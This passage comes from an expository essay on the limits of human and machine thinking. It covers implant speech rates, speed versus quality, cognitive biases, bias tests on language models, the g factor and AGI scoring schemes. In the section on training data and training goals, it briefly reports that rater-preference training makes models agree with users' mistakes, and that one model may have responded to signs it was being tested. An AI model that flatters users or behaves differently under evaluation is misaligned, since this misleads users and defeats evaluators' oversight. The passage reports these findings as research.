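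An implant in daily use shows how steep the narrowing is. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface for speech*, describe a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that has left him paralysed and barely able to speak. He has 256 electrodes in the part of the brain that controls speech. When he tries to talk, the system works in four steps:

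1. The electrodes take about 7.7 million measurements a second.
2. A computer condenses these into 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds, or 25,600 numbers a second.
3. A neural network estimates which speech sound he is attempting, choosing among 41 options every 80 milliseconds. Even if every option were equally likely, this could carry at most 67 bits per second.
4. Language models turn the sounds into words, at an average of 56 words a minute. By the conversion used for typing, that is about 4.7 bits per second.

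He then rates each sentence and can edit it by moving his eyes or a cursor. Of 183,060 sentences, 53 per cent were correct without any edits, 13 per cent were correct after he edited them, and 26 per cent were mostly correct.

Most of what disappears along the way is noise or is unrelated to the words, so the early steps are not wasteful. Angle compares them to a speed camera, which needs a sharp photograph to read a number plate even though the plate holds only a few characters. More electrodes make decoding more accurate, but with diminishing returns. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes the relationship as log-linear, so each doubling of electrodes improves accuracy by roughly the same amount.

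The last step, selecting what to communicate, is the hardest to speed up. A word can become active in the brain because someone is about to say it, but also because they are reading it, imagining it or deciding not to say it. Recording more of the brain gives the computer more candidate words, but the person still has to select among them. Jiang accepts that software can reduce this effort by predicting what the person wants. He expects substantial early gains but doubts that they would continue over several orders of magnitude.

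Serruya, a researcher on neural implants, thinks the attention to bandwidth is misplaced. *From a surgeon's stroke to a third hemisphere* (Serruya, 2026) argues that more recording channels do not change the brain's own pace, just as more ports do not speed up a computer's processor. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the speed limit on conscious thought.

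### How much faster an interface could be

Larger gains may still be possible. Every measurement behind the 10-bit estimate comes from people using their natural senses and bodies, so the estimate doesn't rule out a faster inner stream of plans or meanings. Jiang considers this an open empirical question. People also read at 28 to 45 bits per second, which suggests that they can handle language several times faster than they type it. An interface that let them write as fast as they read would be a great improvement, although it would make writing three to five times faster rather than a thousand times.

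Predictive software could save more time by offering whole sentences to choose from. This would not raise the person's own information rate by Zheng and Meister's measure, because text that a computer can predict carries little new information. The software could still be very useful for routine letters.

The rates that patients have reached so far are well below that of healthy speech:

| Method | Words per minute | Words wrong |
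|---|---|---|
| Head-operated mouse, the ALS patient's earlier aid | 6.3 | not given |
| His implant, copying sentences by silent speech | 49.7 | 3.5% |
| His implant, everyday use | 56 | not measured |
| Another patient's implant, 125,000-word vocabulary (2023) | 62 | 23.8% |
| Another patient's implant, 1,024-word vocabulary (2023) | 78 | 25.5% |
| Natural conversation between healthy people | 160 | – |

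A fast communication system is of little use if its vocabulary is too limited. *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones, 2026) multiplies the information a system conveys about each word it supports by the chance that it supports the word the user wants. If a user is equally likely to want any of 1,000 words, a system that decodes 50 of them perfectly conveys only 0.28 bits per intended word, while one that covers all 1,000 but is right half the time conveys 3.98. By this measure, a 50-word system from 2021 conveyed at most 4.7 per cent of the information in the words of everyday spoken English, and a 2024 version of the ALS patient's implant conveyed 93.7 per cent.

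The implant increased this patient's communication speed about ninefold. He has used it for more than 3,800 hours at home, and it lets him work full time. The gain is so large because the implant bypasses the damaged route from his brain to his muscles. A healthy person has no such damage and already talks almost three times as fast as he communicates with the implant.

The best implants are already faster than ordinary typing on a smartphone, which *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* puts at 36 words a minute, but they are slower than a computer mouse. The same patient controls a cursor at 2.9 bits per second, while *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured about 5 to 6 bits per second for people using a mouse and less than 0.5 for the same people using an interface that needs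 no surgery. The tasks differed, so this is only a rough comparison.

Better decoding also makes other delays more noticeable. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) identifies feedback, correction and calibration as a growing share of communication time. When the ALS patient finishes speaking a sentence of 20 words or more, his newer system typically takes about five more seconds to finalise it.

Sending information into the brain raises similar problems. Stimulation might help people learn skills faster, but Jiang doubts that anyone could copy a whole skill from one brain to another. A pianist's pattern of brain activity suits that pianist's hands, muscles and years of practice, and another person's body would not respond to it the same way. He leaves open whether facts and abstract ideas would be easier to transfer.

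### What speed alone gives a machine

An interface leaves the brain's pace unchanged, but a mind that runs on a computer could move to faster hardware, which would speed up all its internal processes, including its choices. Sotala calculates that a 10 per cent speed advantage would give such a mind more than an extra month of thinking each year. Speed is an obvious advantage in a contest of reactions, and according to Zheng and Meister, programs that play the video game StarCraft against people in tournaments have to slow their actions to a human rate.

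Most work also includes steps that faster thinking does not shorten. Amdahl's law, introduced earlier for parallel processors, applies here too, with $f$ as the share of the work that speeds up and $n$ as how many times faster that share gets.

A 100-day research project might consist of 90 days of thinking and 10 days of waiting for an experiment. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster would finish the thinking in about two hours but still wait 10 days. With $f = 0.9$ and $n = 1000$, the project's speed-up is $1/(0.1 + 0.0009)$, or about 9.9. Even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only 10 times faster. The same arithmetic applies when one ability improves and the others that a job requires do not.

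John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people with more computing power usually take on larger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. The fast mind could spend the full 100 days on its project, with 10 days of experiments and 90 days of thinking. It would then do as much thinking as an ordinary mind does in 90,000 days. Counting the experiments, the total amount of work rises by a factor of

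$$(1-f) + fn = 0.1 + 900 = 900.1,$$

where $f$ is now the share of the fast mind's own time that it spends thinking.

Amdahl's law gives the time saved on a fixed job, and Gustafson's formula gives the amount of work done in a fixed time. Neither measures what the work is worth. Almost 250 years of thought about the results of a ten-day experiment might produce a great theory, but most of it might also be repetition.

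### Speed and quality

In his 1993 essay on superhuman intelligence, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed. He doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would produce any human insight. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom similarly separates a mind that does everything a human mind can do, only much faster, from one that is no faster but much cleverer. At ten thousand times human speed, the fast mind could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, but it might never have an idea that was beyond every human being.

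Early language models resembled Vinge's dog in some ways. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, could write faster than any typist, but its longer texts tended to become incoherent, and generating more of them did not fix this.

Extra time can nevertheless improve answers, if a mind uses it to try many possibilities and check them. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a chance $p$ of being right, the attempts are independent, and the mind can recognise a right answer. Its chance of success after $k$ attempts is

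$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If each independent attempt at a problem has a one in a thousand chance of being right, a thousand attempts will include at least one success 63 per cent of the time, and five thousand will do so more than 99 per cent of the time. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 largely in this way, examining some 200 million positions a second although it evaluated each one less well than he did. Language models also often do better when they can reason at length.

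Three conditions limit how much speed can improve quality. First, the mind must be able to produce the right answer. If $p$ is zero, more attempts don't help, which is presumably the case for a dog faced with a theorem. People can do more, because a person with pencil and paper can follow any written procedure, including one that a cleverer mind devised. But a procedure with $10^{15}$ steps would take 32 million years at one step a second, and 32 years even for a person working a million times faster.

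Faster thinking helps less when the number of possibilities grows quickly. A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, so looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of positions by about 35. If a program that examines every line becomes a thousand times faster, it can look only about two moves further, one for each player. Skipping lines that cannot affect the choice of move roughly doubles that gain. Better judgement about which moves deserve attention can therefore help more than a large increase in speed.

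The mind must also be able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose again that one attempt in a thousand is right, and that the mind accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in a hundred. Then only about 9 per cent of the answers it accepts are right. Faster thinking produces more accepted answers but doesn't change that percentage, and repeating the check does not help if it makes the same mistakes each time.

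Reliable checks exist for chess games, mathematical proofs and many computer programs, so speed should improve answers most in those fields. In other fields, answers may have to be tested in the outside world. A very fast mind could design a thousand drugs in a morning, but it would still have to wait years for the trial results.

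## Biases and mental shortcuts

A cognitive bias is a systematic tendency to err in one direction. If a hundred people guess the weight of an ox, their random errors mostly cancel out, but if everyone tends to guess too low, the average is too low as well. Thinking faster does not correct this kind of error. Whether an engineer can build a mind without a particular bias depends on what causes the bias.

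### Three sources of bias

The first source of bias is too little computation, as in Sotala's example of predicting a company's growth from its growth so far. Suppose sales have doubled every year and now stand at £20 million. Five more doublings would bring them to £640 million, which is impossible if the whole market is worth £300 million. Noticing this takes a second calculation, which people skip when they rely on intuition but can do if they think for longer.

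Other biases come from assumptions that suited an older environment. Our ancestors had to predict other people constantly and never had to predict a machine, so people tend to treat every mind as a human one. In 1996 Justin Barrett and Frank Keil found that people who believed God could do everything at once still misremembered stories as if God had to finish with one prayer before turning to another. More thinking does not fix this unless the person also changes the assumption.

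Motives are the third source of bias. Suppose a company's founder has a one in five chance of succeeding. Few people will join her if she believes this and admits it, but she may win the allies she needs if she sincerely believes her chances are four in five. Because the false belief helps her, a cleverer founder might only find better arguments for it. The remedy is to change what she gains from her beliefs, for instance by rewarding accurate forecasts.

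One bias can have several sources. A founder, for example, might be overconfident partly because she has not had time to imagine what could go wrong. If an extra hour of thought lowers her estimate of her chances, too little computation was at least part of the cause.

### When a shortcut is the best policy

A bias that comes from too little computation need not be a mistake, because thinking uses time and effort that a person could spend on something else. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose judging a mental shortcut by the value of its results minus the cost of the thinking. In simplified form, the best shortcut is

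$$h^* = \arg\max_h \left\{ \mathbb{E}[u(\text{result} \mid h)] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(h)] \right\}.$$

Here $u$ is the value of the decision that shortcut $h$ leads to, and the search covers only shortcuts that a human brain can carry out. Suppose a shopper could compare every kettle on the market and find one worth £5 more to her than the first good one she sees. If the comparison takes an hour that she values at £15, she is better off buying the first good one. The economist Herbert Simon called choosing the first good enough option satisficing.

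Nobody has to solve the equation in their head, which would itself take effort. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution and learning have already found good shortcuts for most decisions. To test this for a particular skill, a researcher describes the problem, lists the possible mental operations and the time and effort each takes, works out the best strategy and compares it with what people do. If the two differ, the researcher can revise the assumptions about time and effort and try again.

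That last step is a weakness, because a theorist who can keep revising the costs can make almost any habit look rational. The theory is more convincing when an experimenter sets the costs. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how closely people approach the ideal. They also cite work in which people earned less than they could have because they gathered too much evidence before judging which way a cloud of dots was moving, so people can depart from the ideal by being too cautious as well as too hasty.

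### Anchoring

In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested anchoring, the effect of an initial number on later estimates. They spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it showed, then asked for an exact estimate. The median estimate was 25 per cent among people who saw the number 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw 65. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people start from the number, adjust towards a better answer and stop too soon.

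Stopping early can be the best policy, as Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, argue. Their model improves an estimate through a series of random steps, but a simpler version shows the reasoning. Suppose a first guess is typically $D$ minutes from the truth, and each adjustment leaves a fraction $r$ of the distance. If a minute of error costs $c_e$ points and an adjustment costs $c_t$, then making $n$ adjustments costs on average

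$$c_e D r^n + c_t n.$$

Suppose the starting distance $D$ is 16 minutes, each adjustment halves the remaining distance, and each minute of error loses the person 10 points. The first adjustment saves 80 points, the second 40 and the third 20. If each adjustment deducts 30 points, the person should stop after two, with a quarter of the original error left. If each deducts 15, the person should make a third, which halves the remaining error.

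Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested whether people respond to these costs. Participants predicted when a bus would leave, using its timetable and ten past departures. In different rounds they lost points for errors, for time, for both or for neither. In a second experiment, other participants first said whether the bus would leave before or after a given time, which served as an anchor. The table gives the share of the distance from the starting point to the true departure time that people covered:

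| What cost points | Own starting guess | Anchor supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Only errors | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Neither | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Both | 42.5% | 32.0% |
| Only time | 19.6% | 24.5% |

People adjusted their estimates more when errors were costly and less when time was costly. Because buses are unpredictable, even a perfect forecaster would not have adjusted all the way, so the differences between rounds are better evidence than the shortfall in any one round. Those differences show that people trade accuracy against time in the right direction, but not that they find the best balance.

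Stopping early also doesn't explain why anyone would start from a number on a wheel of fortune. In ordinary conversation, people seldom mention a number unless it is relevant, so participants may take the wheel's number as a hint. If so, anchoring comes partly from an assumption that doesn't hold in the laboratory, and making thinking less effortful would remove only part of it.

### Abilities that limits may have produced

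Griffiths applies similar reasoning to human intelligence as a whole. Psychologists see people as error-prone decision-makers, while computer scientists admire how many problems a single human brain can solve. He argues that limited resources explain both the errors and the skill, and traces a group of abilities to each of three limits.

People learn quickly because they have limited time to learn. A lifetime is well under a million hours, and anyone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived long enough to learn. People therefore rely on inductive biases, which are the factors other than the data that influence what a learner concludes. Machines can often use more data instead. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained on over 400 billion tokens, which Griffiths equates to more than 5,000 years of continuous speech.

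People break problems into parts because they can do only a limited amount of computation. Any Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but finding such a short solution takes a lot of computation. The fastest human solvers use about 50 moves and work through intermediate goals, with methods that fit in a short booklet. Go programs can choose a move for a small advantage many steps later, and experts have found some of the programs' moves alien because they could see no goal behind them.

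Unlike machines, people cannot copy what one brain has learned into another, so they developed a culture of language, teaching, writing and institutions that accumulates knowledge over generations. The three limits also make each other worse, since a short life leaves less time for slow thinking, and poor communication makes it harder to draw on other people's thinking.

Griffiths expects that AI systems without these limits may lack the abilities that go with them. His account of where the abilities came from is plausible but incomplete. As he notes, all vertebrates share the limits, but only humans pass on knowledge in writing.

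People can keep an ability after the limit that led them to develop it is lifted. Someone who learned to cook because restaurants were too expensive can still cook after a pay rise. A mind that never had the limit might also acquire the ability another way. Language models train on far more text than anyone could read, yet they can pick up a new task from a few examples in the context window, and they divide long problems into steps. They probably learned some of this from the writing of people who had these limits.

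No real machine has unlimited computing power. Most planning problems, like chess, are too large for even very fast hardware to search in full, so breaking them into parts remains useful.

### Training people to avoid biases

In 2015, Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported one of the most successful attempts to reduce people's biases. Participants either played a computer game that gave them practice and personal feedback or watched an instructional video. One experiment covered three biases, including confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Another covered three more, including anchoring. The games reduced bias by at least 32 per cent immediately and at least 24 per cent two months or more later. For the videos, both minimum reductions were about 19 per cent.

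The benefit can carry over to a realistic decision. In 2019 Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge gave the training to graduate students, some before and some after they worked on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Nobody told the students that the case was connected to the training. Those who had already trained were less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed the initial hypothesis.

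This is transfer to a new setting, but the training had covered that bias. It is not evidence that people became better at avoiding other biases or at reasoning in general. Most of the measured bias also remained, so the students had probably learned to check their intuitions in some situations without changing the intuitions much.

If biases came mainly from too little computation, people with higher general intelligence should have fewer of them. Sotala's evidence for this link is 1998 work by Keith Stanovich and Richard West. But in 2008 they reported that anchoring, framing and many other biases were unrelated to students' scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test that correlates strongly with IQ. Higher scorers did do better on some problems, such as judging whether an argument was valid when its conclusion was hard to believe.

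Their explanation is that intelligence helps only after a person notices that an intuitive answer needs checking. In many of the experiments, each student saw only one version of a question, so nothing suggested that its wording mattered. University students also differ less in ability than the whole population, which makes any correlation harder to detect. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that raising general intelligence would remove every bias, or that people with many biases must score poorly on intelligence tests.

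### Framing in language models

Language models help separate the sources of bias, because they learn from human writing but do not run on a human brain. Researchers have often tested them on framing, the effect of describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 experiment, people chose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble to protect 600 people from a disease. When the certain option was described as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose it. When the same option was described as 400 people dying, only 22 per cent did.

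Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave similar choices to models that had to answer without reasoning first. In some runs a model could first read up to four cards with more information about the options. The framing gap is the difference, in percentage points, between how often a model chose the safe option under the two wordings:

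| Model | Gap with no cards | Gap with up to four cards |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 7 |

Among 198 students who faced the same kind of choice, the gap was 19 points for decisions made after reading at most one card. This comparison is rough, because the students saw different topics under each wording. The gaps with cards may be smaller because most of the cards counted against the gamble, pushing the models towards the safe option whatever the wording.

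### Whether reasoning first removes the bias

If these gaps came from too little computation, models that reason before they answer should have smaller ones. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) found this in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, which compared how 20 models and 360 people chose between gambles. Conversational models were highly sensitive to framing, more so than people, while reasoning models were not. The leading reasoning models' choices had a correlation of 0.86 to 1 with those of an ideal agent that maximises its expected payoff. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models and 0.14 for people. The figure for people was low partly because the researchers had picked gambles on which people usually depart from the ideal.

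The difference seems to come more from training than from how much a model writes. Versions of the same open model moved close to the ideal if their developers had trained them in mathematical reasoning. Conversational models often made worse choices when asked for a mathematical explanation than when asked for a single sentence.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, reached a less favourable result with seven models and 30 management scenarios covering six biases. Each scenario had a neutral version and one with a biasing detail, such as an irrelevant number. The bias score is

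$$s = k\,\frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n-1},$$

where $\mu_T$ and $\mu_C$ are the average answers with and without the detail, $n$ is the number of points on the answer scale, and $k$ is 1 or −1, so that a positive score means a shift in the human direction. The average score for anchoring was 0.163, or about 1.6 points on an 11-point scale. Reasoning models were no less biased than matched models that answered directly, and scores did not reliably fall as a model reasoned for longer.

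The models in this experiment reasoned only briefly, with GPT-5.1 using fewer than 120 tokens on average and Claude Haiku 4.5 at most about 620. The type of question probably matters too. Ge and colleagues stated every payoff and probability in their gambles, so a model can calculate the best choice. Management scenarios often allow no such calculation, so extra reasoning has no definite error to correct.

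Other results are also mixed. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) found that a reasoning model was less susceptible to anchoring when it negotiated prices. But *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that when four small models were asked to explain their reasoning first, their tendency to favour an option because of its place in the list grew in three of them and reversed in the fourth. All these models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, which may do better.

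### Training data and training goals

People and machines can show the same bias for different reasons. *Shared Minds* (Tremblay, Marois and colleagues, 2026) reviews 363 articles and argues that both rely on comparable mechanisms, such as recognising statistical patterns. A model might also show a human bias simply because it learned from text that contains it.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied which stage of training gives rise to biases in language models. Developers first pretrain a model to predict a huge body of text, then fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good responses. The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, each on its own instruction data and, separately, on the other's, then measured 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction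 data.

Fine-tuning still had large effects. T5, one of the pretrained models, had almost no tendency to accept valid arguments more readily when their conclusions were believable (a score of −0.03), but its usual fine-tuning raised the score to 0.50. The two pretrained models differed in design as well as data, so the experiment points to pretraining but doesn't prove that the pretraining text was responsible.

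A model's training data may also have included descriptions of the bias. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B showed almost no framing effect until the prompt named the effect. It then chose the safe option 99.4 per cent of the time under gain wording and 37.5 per cent under loss wording. In people, the effect would hardly depend on hearing its name. The model may have been reproducing a result from its training data, or responding to signs that it was being tested.

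Training can create an incentive similar to the founder's motive for overconfidence. Developers often reward models for answers that human raters prefer. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistake over a correct one. Training on such ratings teaches a model to agree with users, and longer reasoning may only make its agreement more persuasive.

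Developers can change a model's data and rewards far more easily than anyone can change a brain, but they can also overcorrect. In Kraishan's experiment, the models' average framing score was −0.336, meaning they responded to the wording in the opposite direction from people, possibly because developers had trained them to give answers that look rational. A model with this reversed bias would pass a test for the human bias alone, even though its choices still depended on wording that should make no difference.

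## How separate abilities combine into general intelligence

Doubling a mind's working memory without changing anything else would improve its performance on tasks that used to overload that memory. Whether the mind would become more capable in general depends on how its abilities combine. The best-studied clue to how abilities combine is a pattern in human test scores.

### Why test scores rise together

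The correlations that Spearman found hold even between tasks as different as defining words and rotating shapes in the mind.

The g factor can summarise much of this pattern. If $n$ tests all have the same positive correlation $r$ with each other, the strongest factor accounts for this share of the variance, or total spread, in the scores:

$$\frac{1+(n-1)\,r}{n}.$$

If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, their first principal component explains 55 per cent of the variance in scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the usual figure for people at 40 to 60 per cent.

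Krakauer distinguishes g as a statistic, which summarises the correlations between mental abilities, from g as a cause, which would be a real capacity in the brain that makes a person better or worse at everything. Few people doubt that g summarises the correlations well, but it may be only a summary, as a school's average mark summarises its pupils' marks without causing any of them. Psychologists have proposed several causes for the correlations, and these lead to different predictions about what happens when one ability improves.

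### A single cause

Spearman's own explanation was that every test draws on one general capacity, plus a skill of its own:

$$x_i = \lambda_i\, g + s_i.$$

Here $x_i$ is a person's score on test $i$, $g$ is their general capacity, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the test depends on $g$, and $s_i$ is a skill that matters only for that test. If $\lambda_i$ is 0.7 for every test, raising $g$ by 10 points raises every score by 7. Raising $s_i$ by 10 points raises the score on test $i$ by 10 but leaves $g$ and all the other scores unchanged.

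On this account, lifting a particular limit improves other abilities only if the limit is part of whatever produces $g$. Spearman thought of that cause as mental energy, while the psychologist Arthur Jensen thought of it as the speed or efficiency of the brain's processing. If Jensen was right, faster neurons would improve almost every mental ability, while a better memory for digits would improve little else.

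### Many overlapping processes

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that correlations between test scores do not require a single cause. Suppose a mind has 1,000 small, independent processes and each test draws on a random 500 of them. Any two tests then share about 250 processes, and their scores correlate at about 0.5. In general, if two tests draw on fractions $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the processes, the expected correlation is $\sqrt{p_1 p_2}$.

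In Thomson's model, training for one test raises scores on other tests to the extent that they use the processes that the training improved. If training slightly improved all 500 processes behind one test, scores on every other test would rise about half as much. But practice on one task may improve only a few processes, and scores on tests that don't use those few would not change.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway refined this idea in 2016 as process overlap theory. They proposed that some processes take part in far more tests than others, mainly the ones that control attention and keep information in working memory. They also proposed that strength elsewhere can't make up for a failure in one of these. In a simplified version, a person solves a problem only if both the general process and the specialised one succeed, so the chances multiply:

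$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{general process}) \times P(\text{specialised process}).$$

Suppose the general process succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and the specialised processes for verbal and spatial problems each succeed 90 per cent of the time. The person then solves 54 per cent of each kind of problem. Improving the general process to 80 per cent raises both scores to 72 per cent. Perfecting the verbal process instead raises the verbal score only to 60 per cent and leaves the spatial score at 54 per cent.

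Of the explanations for g, this one most strongly supports the idea that a larger working memory would raise general ability. It also makes the idea easy to test, because people whose working memory improved should do better on many tests they never practised.

### Abilities that help each other grow

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities correlate because they support each other during development. For example, a child with a larger vocabulary can follow more complicated explanations, which exercises her reasoning, and better reasoning helps her work out what new words mean.

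In their model, each ability grows until it settles at a level that depends partly on the others. With two abilities, the final levels are

$$x_1 = K_1 + M x_2, \qquad x_2 = K_2 + M x_1.$$

$K_1$ and $K_2$ are the levels the abilities would reach on their own, and $M$ is the strength of the support. Substituting one equation into the other gives

$$x_1 = \frac{K_1 + M K_2}{1-M^2}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{K_2 + M K_1}{1-M^2}.$$

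If $M$ is 0.2, raising $K_1$ by 1 raises the first ability by about 1.04 and the second by about 0.21. The extra 0.04 arises because the improved second ability gives the first more support. If $K_1$ and $K_2$ vary equally across people, the two abilities correlate at about 0.38, even if $K_1$ and $K_2$ are unrelated.

How much a gain spreads depends heavily on $M$ and on the number of abilities. If ten abilities all support each other equally, raising one of the $K$ values by 1 raises the sum of all ten abilities by $1/(1-9M)$. This is about 1.8 if $M$ is 0.05, which is a modest side benefit, but 10 if $M$ is 0.1, which is a large general gain.

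Some evidence suggests that abilities support each other's growth. In 2017 Rogier Kievit and colleagues reported on 785 people aged 14 to 25 who took the same tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who began with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who began with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. The study was observational, however, so something else, such as better schooling, could have contributed to both.

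In this model, an improvement in one ability also takes time to improve others. Better memory in a child could improve her reasoning over years of learning, but the same change in an adult who has stopped learning might improve nothing else. Similarly, a language model whose weights no longer change can't use a repaired ability to develop new ones until its developers train it again.

### When the weakest ability sets the limit

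Abilities may also combine as parts of one system, so that a weakness in one limits the whole system. A translator who is fluent in French but knows no Spanish can't translate between the two, and improving her French won't help.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a formula called the generalised mean to express how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. For $n$ abilities with scores $s_1$ to $s_n$, it is

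$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

When $p$ is 1, this is the arithmetic mean, and a strength fully offsets an equal weakness. As $p$ approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the $n$th root of the scores' product. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, which gives weaknesses more weight. As $p$ falls without limit, it approaches the lowest score, so only the weakest ability counts.

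Consider a mind with nine abilities at 0.8 and one at 0.1:

| Change | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Raise the weak ability to 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Raise one strong ability to 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

Repairing the weak ability brings every measure to 0.8, while perfecting a strong one barely changes any of them. This is partly because the weak ability has more room to improve. But even a small gain in the weak ability raises the geometric mean 8 times as much as an equal gain in a strong one, and the harmonic mean 64 times as much. The arithmetic mean rises by the same amount in either case.

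These large gains require the other abilities to be good already. If a second ability were at 0.15, repairing the first would raise the minimum only from 0.10 to 0.15, because the second ability would then be the limit.

The formula is a scoring rule, and nobody has measured which value of $p$ describes a real mind. The right value probably also differs between tasks. A deaf person, who would score zero for hearing, can be an excellent mathematician but can't tune a piano by ear.

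### A definition of AGI with ten parts

The choice of formula matters when measuring artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define it in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) as AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They took ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts a century of human test results into a hierarchy with g at the top, broad abilities below it and narrow skills at the bottom. Each ability earns up to 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI.

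They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
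| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The zero for memory storage comes from failing questions such as what the user and the model discussed yesterday. Models could get around this by keeping long records in the context window, but Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and argue that such workarounds become expensive and fail over weeks of work. The working memory score is low because GPT-5 earned full marks for text but only a quarter of the marks for images and none for sound.

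A weakness in one ability can also lower the score for another. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) describes results on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which people complete a pattern of shapes. Leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text instead of images. Evidently they could do much of the reasoning, but poor vision lowered their scores. Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, thought only memory storage still needed a research breakthrough. He gave a 50 per cent chance that a company would release a model with a score above 95 by the end of 2028.

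### Disputes about the total

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, yet they add their ten ability scores together, so a zero in one ability lowers the total by only 10 points. They acknowledge that a system with a total of 90 and no memory storage would be "functionally impaired by a form of 'amnesia'", and they recommend publishing all ten scores.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that weighting abilities equally is itself a strong claim. A slow system can still learn, but one that retains nothing can't build on its experience, so Reynolds wants each ability weighted by how much the others depend on it. Measuring that dependence would mean damaging or improving one ability and observing the effect on the others, which nobody could ethically do to people's memories. As a stopgap, Reynolds suggests weights based mainly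 on how strongly each ability correlates with g in people.

Those weights do not fix the problem. They give reasoning 14 per cent and memory storage only 7, less than it had before. They raise GPT-5's total from 57 to about 64, and GPT-4's from 27 to about 30. In a weighted sum, a missing ability can lower the total by no more than its own weight, so representing a bottleneck requires a different formula.

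Fourati rescored both models with the generalised mean, starting from a total of 58 for GPT-5 instead of the published 57:

| How scores combine | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean ($p = 1$) | 27% | 58% |
| Halfway ($p = 0.5$) | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean ($p = 0$) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean ($p = -1$) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all $p$ from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

Fourati also simulated a version of GPT-5 in which the memory storage score rose from 0 to 30 per cent and the other scores stayed the same. The arithmetic mean rises by only 3 points, but the geometric mean, calculated with the same formula as before, rises from 16 to about 55 per cent. How much the repair raises general intelligence therefore depends on how the abilities combine.

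The stricter figures also rest on arbitrary choices. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth of full marks. Using a hundredth instead would give GPT-5 about 39 per cent rather than 16. The result also depends on how finely the scorer divides the abilities. When Fourati recalculated on-the-spot reasoning from its five parts with a weighted geometric mean, GPT-5's score for it fell from 70 to 19 per cent, because GPT-5 had scored zero on one part. If abilities are divided finely enough, any mind, including a human one, will score near zero on some part.

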